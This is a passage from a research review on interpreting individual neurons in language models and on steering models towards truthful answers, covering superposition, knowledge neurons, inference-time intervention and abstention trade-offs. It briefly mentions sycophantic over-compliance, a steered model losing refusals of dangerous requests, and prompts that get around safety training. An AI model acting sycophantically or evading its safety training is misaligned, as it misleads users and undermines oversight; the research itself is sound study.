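Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic had a rater score the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

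This matters for H-neurons because a classifier trained on trivia reflects only how a neuron behaves on trivia. Suppose a neuron is active on rare surnames and on legal Latin. Rare surnames often go with wrong answers, so the classifier gives the neuron a positive weight. But its activity in a contract wouldn't be evidence of an error, and suppressing it might damage the model's legal writing. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as the problem of reverse inference. They can't tell what a person is thinking from an active brain region, because the region isn't tied to a single mental function.

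A neuron's label can also depend on which texts researchers use. They usually choose the label by collecting the passages that activate the neuron most and looking for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with several collections of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Within one collection, a neuron often seemed to stand for a single clear concept, but in another it seemed to stand for a different one. Gao and colleagues selected their H-neurons using a single trivia dataset, so a description based on those questions could fail on other texts.

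Units other than neurons may describe a network better. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in the image model AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations that were easier to understand. AlexNet is much older than today's language models and has a different design, so this is only indirect evidence about them.

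### Five concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts.

A numerical example shows both the benefit and the drawback. The activations of neurons A and B are the coordinates of a point, and five concepts are points spaced equally around a circle. To test for a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the concept's matching coordinate and adds the two products. It counts the concept as present if the sum is above 0.5.

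| Concept | Activations of A and B | Score when only "oceans" is present | Score when "oceans" and "chemistry" are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceans | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 |
| Sport | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Chemistry | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Film | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| Law | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The layer always identifies the right concept when only one appears, but when oceans and chemistry appear together, it misses both and detects sport. If each concept appears independently in one text out of 100, this pair appears in only one out of 10,000, so the network may gain more from the three extra concepts than it loses through such errors. Anthropic trained a very small network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, to see whether it would use a strategy like this.

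Neuron A looks polysemantic here. It is strongly active for oceans, weakly active for sport and law, and negative for chemistry and film. Switching it off would disturb all five concepts.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts, one as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere with each other. A network can therefore have neurons that are confusing even when it has enough of them to give each concept its own.

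Researchers disagree about how much superposition real models use, and where. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the standard view at Anthropic, that models use superposition to increase their capacity and that each neuron contributes to different features in different contexts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons include that overlaps everywhere would create too much interference and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. If she is right, the vectors that a neuron reads could be in superposition even though the neuron has a limited role.

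### Knowledge neurons

A neuron could also affect truthfulness by storing a particular fact. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for such neurons in BERT. The researchers gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as the name of Ireland's capital, and worded each fact in several ways. They estimated each neuron's effect on the right answer with integrated gradients, a method Li and colleagues later used to find truth neurons, and kept the neurons that had a large effect across many of the wordings.

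This left about four neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%. The idea that models store facts in feed-forward neurons became known as the *knowledge neuron thesis*.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the thesis in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They applied the same methods to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun, and found neurons for that too. This choice isn't a fact about the world, so the methods seem to find neurons that favour certain words in certain patterns, whether or not the pattern expresses knowledge.

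They also found that changing the neurons usually shifted probabilities without changing which word was most likely. If the probability of "Dublin" falls by 29%, from 0.80 to 0.57, the model still answers "Dublin".

Finally, Niu and colleagues argued that a real change to a stored fact should also change equivalent statements. A model edited to give Cork as Ireland's capital should also complete "Cork is the capital of" with "Ireland". Existing editing methods did poorly on such tests. They concluded that the thesis was an oversimplification at best, and that researchers had to look beyond feed-forward weights to explain how models express facts.

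### Searching for an athlete's sport

The most thorough attempt to trace a fact through individual neurons largely failed. In the 2023 post series *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They tested it on 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, using prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

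Nanda and colleagues first narrowed down where the model looks up the sport. The first two attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn the result into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. This matches the recall pathway Geva and colleagues had described. Nanda's team then tried to explain what the neurons in those five feed-forward layers do.

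The researchers' simplest hypothesis was that certain neurons act as a logical AND. Such a neuron would be active only when "Michael" comes right before "Jordan", and would then output every fact about him stored in the model. The same neurons should therefore matter for every fact about Jordan. To check this, the researchers replaced the activations of single neurons and measured the effect on several different facts. The effects were hardly correlated, so finding the neurons that mattered for one fact barely helped predict which mattered for another. Later layers also relied on the results of earlier ones, whereas the hypothesis required a single step.

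A more elaborate hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble the name and the later ones look up the result. Scrambling would help keep the model from concluding that someone called Michael Duncan plays basketball just because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan do. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe on their output should identify the sport no better than chance, but its accuracy rose steadily through these layers. The researchers did find that the layers break up the simple sum of first name and surname, so the hypothesis may be partly right.

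They also found a neuron in layer 5 that was more active on baseball players than on other athletes and connected directly to an attention head that retrieves the sport. It partly amplified a baseball signal that earlier layers had produced. But in ordinary text it was often active on other sport-related material, so even this promising neuron had no single meaning.

Nanda and colleagues could not trace the lookup to specific neurons, or even to a single layer. They suggest that this is to be expected with memorisation. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so there is no general rule for the model to learn, and nothing in training favours tidy intermediate steps. In a later comment, Nanda called the results fairly negative and wrote that they had moved him away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models.

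The failure is informative, but it concerns one kind of fact in one small model, and the researchers acknowledge they could test only some of the possible hypotheses. They also don't expect sparse autoencoders to solve the problem. A feature for "plays basketball" would show how the model represents the answer, but not how its weights produce that answer from the person's name.

### Circuits made of neurons

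Arora and colleagues revived the case for explaining models through their neurons with an experiment on grammar. They asked how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". Some of their sentences put a distracting noun between the two, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

They measured the lead of the right verb form over the wrong one, then replaced every neuron outside a candidate circuit with its average activation. A circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the lead that survives:

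faithfulness = (lead with only the circuit active − lead with all neurons averaged) / (lead in the full model − lead with all neurons averaged)

Suppose the right form leads by 5 points in the full model, by 1 point when every neuron is set to its average, and by 4.6 points when only the circuit works normally. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. This should remove the lead, and if it does, no other neurons can replace the circuit. The test therefore addresses the problem of backup neurons, which can make single-neuron ablations misleading.

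About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they treated each number in a feed-forward layer's output vector as a unit, and each of those numbers mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that these activations are a natural unit because the curve σ acts on each neuron separately, which favors learning different functions in different neurons.

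They also used a better method, called RelP, to estimate each neuron's importance. RelP treats every curved step in the network as multiplication by a number that is fixed for a given input. In the toy neuron from the first section, SiLU turns a gate value of 2 into about 1.76, so RelP treats SiLU as multiplication by 0.88. The researchers can then estimate every neuron's effect in one backward pass through the network, instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. They made the final measurements on the original model, so the simplification affected only which neurons they chose.

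They then applied the method to a factual question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It identified 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Lindsey and colleagues had found similar groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features.

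Arora and colleagues scaled the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its usual value on 50 similar questions. In more than half of them, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Changing a single neuron can therefore be enough to turn a true answer into a false one. *Back Attention* describes the same mistake occurring naturally, but Arora and colleagues didn't examine natural mistakes, so their results don't show whether this neuron causes them.

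The result also doesn't contradict *Fact Finding*. Verb agreement follows a rule that applies to every sentence, and Nanda and colleagues would expect a simple mechanism for that kind of task. In the Dallas case, people chose the 23 neurons by hand, and the researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Does a typical neuron have one main job?

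Two pieces from the interpretability company Goodfire make a broader claim. Cammarata's essay, published in October 2026, proposes as a working hypothesis that neural networks are much tidier than researchers believed. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

In gated models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. Each sign is called a pole, and the two poles add opposite vectors to the stream, so they can have different roles. The 90% figure is for poles, so it doesn't mean that 90% of neurons do only one thing. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still differ.

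According to Cammarata, a neuron that seems to respond to a random mixture of things has usually branched out to related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to also detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata also rejects some of the original evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped find. In 2019, he and Chris Olah described a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model stored the car feature this way so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. When he retrained the same kind of model with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were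 easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

The companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which the neurons of each layer form groups called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers made three main findings:

- **Ablation.** They set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero at every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.
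- **Prediction.** AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. A judge model that received only the description could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge also used the description to estimate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these estimates recovered 73% of the damage that the test could have recovered after ablation.

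For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 1 unit and the test could restore at most 0.8 units, the description would have restored about 0.58. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised known examples would probably fail this second test.

The 95% figure is less impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "Colorado" may be enough to tell a passage about Denver from a recipe, but not to predict how the neuron would respond to a passage about Utah.

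Unlike earlier work, Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's roles by grouping its activations according to the circuits involved, meaning which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. A neuron can therefore play the same role in two texts with nothing obvious in common. The researchers found that most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. They acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and that whether a neuron seems to have one meaning depends partly on what counts as one concept.

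Their conclusions apply mainly to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. Cammarata similarly cautions that the number of jobs he finds for a neuron depends on how weak an activation he counts. His "Titanic" neuron, for instance, is weakly active on sea voyages in general and on steam engines. He also warns against relying on any single score.

### Critics of the neuron revival

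inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models with up to 35 billion weights. The pseudonymous post asked how many neurons each model must keep per token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. A larger model can therefore look sparser even though someone trying to understand its response to one token would have more neurons to examine.

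The critique also found that the headline number for Goodfire's own model depends on which neurons are counted. That model has a *shared expert*, a group of neurons that is active at every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%.

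Much of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also come from measuring them only on tokens that already resemble each other. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai sorted tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. But inneratom-ai hasn't tested this on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token comes up, and leaves the claim that 90% of poles have one job for a later study.

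Average loss poses a more specific problem for research on false answers, because it can hide a large effect on a few tokens. Suppose that every token starts with a loss of 1, and that ablation affects only the 1% of tokens that depend on a rarely used fact. If the loss on those tokens rises to 3.9, the average rises by only 2.9%. The 2.9% figure is therefore compatible with severe damage to the model's recall of obscure facts, although it doesn't show that this damage occurred.

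testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but asks which texts it used. The post argues that a theory proves its worth by predicting what happens in new situations, since that is where unexpected and harmful behaviour appears. It suggests testing neuron descriptions on nonsense text, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around safety training. Bolukbasi and colleagues had reason to raise the same concern in 2021. Questions about invented people and medicines would be a useful addition, because they often lead models to make things up.

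### Looking at what a neuron writes

Most labels describe when a neuron is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

The main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic. But in both cases it adds support for the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active didn't mention that name.

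A neuron's output is more consistent than its inputs partly because the neuron always adds some multiple of one fixed vector. That vector could still mix unrelated concepts, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

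To make the model get facts wrong, the researchers usually had to change many neurons, so they agree with Nanda and colleagues that a fact isn't stored in one place. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the researchers conclude that facts can be both distributed and readable.

If each fact used a different set of three neurons, 20 neurons could represent 1,140 facts. One fact might combine neurons for "John", "Bible" and "author". None of the three would hold the fact by itself, and each would also be used for many other facts, but a person could still recognise why each was used. Real facts involve more neurons with unequal effects, and the combinations could interfere with each other.

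Neurons that people can interpret may also be useful for changing a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap's *Part 2* (2026) reports that steering a model with these neurons works about as well as using trained methods.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons affect how confident a model is without favouring any particular answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these *entropy neurons* work. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. The neurons have unusually long output vectors, but these vectors lie almost entirely in directions that the final conversion into word scores discards.

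Such a neuron still affects the probabilities because the model rescales the stream before converting it into scores. Suppose the stream is the vector (3, 0), where the first number is the lead of "Pacific" over "Indian" and the second has no direct effect on any score. The model rescales the vector to a length of 3, which changes nothing, and "Pacific" gets a probability of about 95% if these are the only two options. If an entropy neuron adds 4 to the second number, the vector becomes (3, 4), with a length of 5, and rescaling reduces it to (1.8, 2.4). The lead of "Pacific" falls to 1.8 and its probability to about 86%.

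Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families with up to 7 billion weights. In a case study, the neurons reduced GPT-2's confidence when it was continuing a passage that had appeared earlier in the text. The researchers also described *token frequency neurons*, which move a model's predictions towards or away from how common each word is in general. A model with no better information can then fall back on common words.

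In the example, the neuron makes the model less confident in "Pacific", which is useful because that answer is wrong. It can't make "Indian" or "I don't know" the top answer, because rescaling shrinks all the differences between scores in the same proportion and keeps their order the same. If the model picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, though, lower confidence will sometimes lead to a different answer.

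Entropy neurons may also affect how a model responds when a prompt contradicts what it has learned. Tighidet and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found in several models that these neurons suppress copying from the context, and that ablating them significantly changes what the models write. The neurons may therefore be linked to the errors that FaithEval's false passages produce. But FaithEval's prompts called for copying, so less copying doesn't always mean a more truthful answer.

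### From a readable neuron to a false answer

Nanda and colleagues found that recalling a fact takes many neurons, and so did Shone and Dunlap. They disagree about whether a person can make sense of what each neuron contributes. They studied different models and different stages of recall, so both could be right about what they examined. The early layers that look up a name may be hard to interpret, while neurons that later add "John" to the output are easy to interpret.

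Neither view implies that one neuron causes a false answer. The neuron that adds "John" helps the model answer correctly when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. If the neuron were equally active when the model was asked about the second Gospel, traditionally credited to Mark, the same output would support a wrong answer. Whether "John" is correct depends on the question, so even a perfect description of what this neuron adds could not identify it as a source of truth or of error.

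A false answer can also arise when every neuron does roughly what it should. Suppose 40 neurons each add 0.1 points to an athlete's correct sport, and the rest of the network gives the wrong sport 3 points more than the correct one. The correct sport wins by 1 point. For a less famous athlete, each of the 40 neurons adds only 0.07 points. Their total falls to 2.8, and the wrong sport wins by 0.2. A researcher could describe all 40 neurons correctly and still find no single one responsible, because the error arises from their combined total being too small.

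The new studies don't test truthfulness directly. Arora and colleagues studied grammar and a few questions that the model could already answer, and Tigges and colleagues predicted when neurons are active. Shone and Dunlap came closer by changing neurons to make a model get facts wrong, but that is different from explaining an error that occurs without intervention. None of these results shows that H-neurons are the right units for explaining hallucination.

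Their methods could still help show what H-neurons do. If descriptions showed that a model's H-neurons respond to unfamiliar names, this would support the suspicion that they predict errors without causing them. If the neurons instead promoted agreement with the user, this would support the over-compliance hypothesis. Such a study would also have to include the correlated neurons that the L1 classifier left out.

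Switching from neurons to directions doesn't remove the difficulty. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third. A label that fits a direction at one strength may therefore be wrong at another. H-neurons could have the same problem, since Gao and colleagues inferred much about these neurons' normal role from the effects of tripling their activations.

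## Steering and editing models towards true answers

Researchers can try to make a model more truthful without fully explaining its errors. They change its activations while it writes, or its weights beforehand, and measure whether its answers improve. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced an influential early method in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They tested it on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants that other researchers built from it.

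### How inference-time intervention works

Inference-time intervention (ITI) changes the outputs of a few attention heads. To choose the heads, Li and colleagues used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. They combined the questions with true and false answers to make 5,918 pairs, ran each pair through the model and recorded the vector that every head produced at the last token. They then took four steps:

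1. They trained a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than guessing, but the best, in layer 14, was right on 83.3% of the pairs held back from training.
2. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024.
3. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average vector for false answers from the average for true ones to get a direction, θ. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction.
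4. Each time the model wrote a token, they added a multiple of θ to the head's output.

With this addition, the attention part of a layer computes

x′ = x + Σ Qₕ(aₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

Here x is the residual stream before the attention heads, aₕ is the vector that head h produces, and Qₕ is a matrix that converts that vector to the size of the stream. The sum runs over all heads in the layer, and θₕ is zero for heads outside the chosen 48. α sets the strength of the shift, and the researchers settled on 15. If σ is 0.2 and θ has length 1, the method adds a vector of length 3 to that head's output. A shift of 15 standard deviations is far outside a head's normal range, but it affects fewer than 5% of the heads.

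The added vector is the same for every question. Li and colleagues point out that developers can therefore build it into the model's fixed *bias* terms, which adds almost no computation when the model runs. But the vector carries no information about the Java Trench or any other particular subject, so it can only change how the model uses what its other components supply.

### What the TruthfulQA score measured

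Li and colleagues had the models write free-form answers and used two other language models to judge whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. ITI raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

The table gives each score before and after ITI. The informative share is the main score divided by the truthful share. The last column shows how often the model gave a true answer a higher probability than the false answers supplied with the question.

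| Model | Truthful | Informative | Main score | True answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Some of the gain in LLaMA and Vicuna came from answers that avoided the question. This partly results from the training data, since at least one of TruthfulQA's reference answers is "I have no comment". A direction computed from such examples can point towards declining to answer as well as towards truth. Li and colleagues found that as they increased α, the model wrote "I have no comment" more often, and the main score first rose and then fell.

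Evasion can't explain Alpaca's result, because its answers stayed informative. But while its written answers were truthful twice as often as before, its ranking of the supplied answers improved by only four points. One possible reason is that sceptical answers score well on TruthfulQA, since many of its questions invite a myth as the answer. A fixed vector could make a model more inclined to deny things, and the model would then give more true and informative answers without recalling any more facts.

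The direction still matters, however. In a separate comparison on LLaMA, pushing the model's activations along random directions raised the main score by less than one point, while ITI raised it by about 12. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, which was better than ITI, and combining the two scored 51.4%.

ITI also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which means the probability it gave to the actual next token typically fell by about half.

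### Tests on ordinary factual questions

Li and colleagues applied the same vectors to TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1%. The model was counted as right if it gave the true answer a higher probability than one plausible false answer, which is much easier than producing the right answer itself. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which converts steering directions into changes to a model's components, uses a similar measure on TruthfulQA. It reports more truthfulness than three other methods for a similar loss of other abilities.

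*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on written answers. The researchers gave 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion weights, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer. They computed a direction from the activations for right and wrong answers, then pushed each model along it at six strengths, three forwards and three backwards. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

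This test was narrower than ITI, which changes dozens of heads at every token. Roy and colleagues changed one layer, once, just before the model began to answer. They acknowledge that a broader intervention might succeed, or that the direction might accompany errors without causing them. Six of the seven models were base models, and the weakest got 90% of the questions wrong. Many of those errors were probably about facts the models had never learned, so steering could not have corrected them.

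Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the TruthfulQA gains as evidence that steering improves recall. Suppressing H-neurons also generally did not raise accuracy.

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A steering method can reduce false answers just by making the model decline to answer more often. The table compares two hypothetical methods on the same 100 questions.

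| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct or abstained | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 56% |
| Method A | 42 | 18 | 40 | 82 | 70% |
| Method B | 58 | 32 | 10 | 68 | 64% |

Method A makes the model cautious, which removes 22 wrong answers but also 8 correct ones. Method B corrects 8 wrong answers. A study would rank A first if it counted every statement without a falsehood as truthful, or if it looked only at the questions the model answered. Only the first column shows that B increased the number of correct answers. Someone who needs medical information might still prefer A, so neither method is better for every purpose, and choosing between them requires all three counts.

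Researchers' scoring rules often hide the difference between a correct answer and a refusal. The judge in *REAL* (2025) marks a pure refusal as truthful and records separately whether it was informative. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, argues that researchers must separately measure factual correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered.

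*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the trade-off in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with the option to abstain. They computed a direction from cases where the model was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining and cases where it was not. When they pushed the model hardest towards low confidence, it abstained on 66.5% of questions and answered 59.2% of the rest correctly. When they pushed it hardest towards high confidence, it abstained on 7.0% and answered 53.7% of the rest correctly.

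For every 100 questions, the cautious setting gives about 20 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, and the confident setting gives about 50 correct and 43 wrong. The confident setting thus adds about 30 correct answers and 29 errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, the cautious setting scores about 6 and the confident setting about 7. If an error loses 3 points instead, they score about −21 and −79, both worse than the 0 a model would score by never answering.

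These figures also show that the cautious model was poor at choosing which questions to decline. It declined two-thirds of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only five or six points higher than the roughly 54% expected if it had declined at random.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing models at the same answer rate. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers, so the first model's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is more reliable. At a fixed answer rate, a method can reduce errors only by improving the answers or by better selecting which ones to withhold. Steering that does neither has no advantage over asking the model to decline more often.

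A direction may also control how firmly a model commits to an answer without tracking whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) steered Gemma 4 along a direction for the confidence it expresses in words, after removing the part shared with another measure of confidence. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained.

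### Steering only some answers

ITI applies the same steering strength whether or not the model was about to make a mistake. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that this can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Its method adapts the strength to each answer and does not steer answers that seem correct. Deciding when to steer is harder for truthfulness than for safety, because a harmful request is usually recognisable from its wording, but it is rarely clear from a question whether the model will get it wrong. The method therefore checks the answer while the model is writing it and can go back to an earlier point.

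*Dr. No* (2026) steers models that answer questions about images, using a gate to set how strongly each input is pushed towards abstaining. It warns that steering every input equally can make a model refuse in general, even when it could have answered correctly. The gate therefore depends on a few autoencoder features associated with abstention. The push is strong when these features are strongly active, and the gate reduces or removes it when they are weakly active.

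Both methods depend on the signal that triggers the intervention. Suppose steering corrects 25% of wrong answers and spoils 6% of correct ones, roughly the rates in Basu and colleagues' medical test. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, steering every answer would correct 2.5 errors and create 5.4. If a detector flagged 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 correct ones, steering only the flagged answers would correct 2 errors and create about 0.5.

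### Comparing neurons, directions and features

Researchers can steer a model through single neurons, directions spread over many neurons, or autoencoder features. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples). They tried to make two Gemma 2 models work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their responses to ordinary instructions.

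A judge model gave each response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises a low score on any of them. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the combined score 0. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
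|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered the models best, and its lead was larger in the bigger model. Good detection did not lead to good steering. The linear probe was among the worst methods for steering, even though it was among the best for detection. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Li and colleagues had found a similar gap, since ITI worked better with the difference between averages than with the direction the probe had learned.

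The low scores for autoencoder features may partly reflect poor labels. Wu and colleagues relied on automatic descriptions, which often name a particular word and miss the broader idea. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the ranking and reports that these features can outperform simple baselines. AxBench also measures whether steering can make a model bring up a topic, which is easier than making it answer correctly. The same push towards the Golden Gate Bridge can be applied to any prompt, whereas the correct answer changes with each question.

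Researchers can use a neuron to steer a model in two ways. Gao and colleagues scaled the activations of H-neurons, which has no effect when a neuron is inactive. Researchers can also add the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, whether or not the neuron is active. For example, adding the toy neuron's vector of (0.5, −1) twice would always raise the lead of "Pacific" over "Indian" by 3 points.

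Shone and Dunlap used neurons' output vectors in this way in *Part 2*. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions of them and estimates of what they add to the output. The vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did, without anyone having to label examples or train a new direction. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

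This makes neurons a practical alternative for changing general behaviour. Correcting facts is probably harder, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons just to make a model get a fact wrong.

Steering can also target individual attention heads. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found a few heads that mainly control style and persona. Steering only those heads changed the persona and damaged the coherence of the text much less than steering the residual stream did. ITI also worked better when it changed only selected heads. In Li and colleagues' tests on LLaMA, the main score was 42.3% with the selected heads and 35.4% with every head.

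Whatever unit they steer, developers need to test more than the target behaviour. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) proposes also checking whether the steered model keeps its unrelated abilities, still refuses harmful requests, and stays safe when someone tries to get around its training. For instance, a model steered to stop refusing harmless questions might also stop refusing dangerous ones. Developers need to run these checks at each steering strength they plan to use, because Hewitt showed that one vector can produce different behaviours at different strengths.

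### Hallucination as a personality trait

Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions treat hallucination as a trait, like sycophancy or cheerfulness. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, they developed a way to identify, monitor and control such traits using *persona vectors*. They compare a model's activations in responses that show a trait with those in responses that don't, such as "evil" and "helpful" answers to the same question about treating animals. The difference is the persona vector, a direction that developers can push the model away from.

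One use is to deal with traits that a model picks up unintentionally during fine-tuning. For example, a developer who trains a model on customer-service conversations could check whether the model's activations have moved along the hallucination vector.

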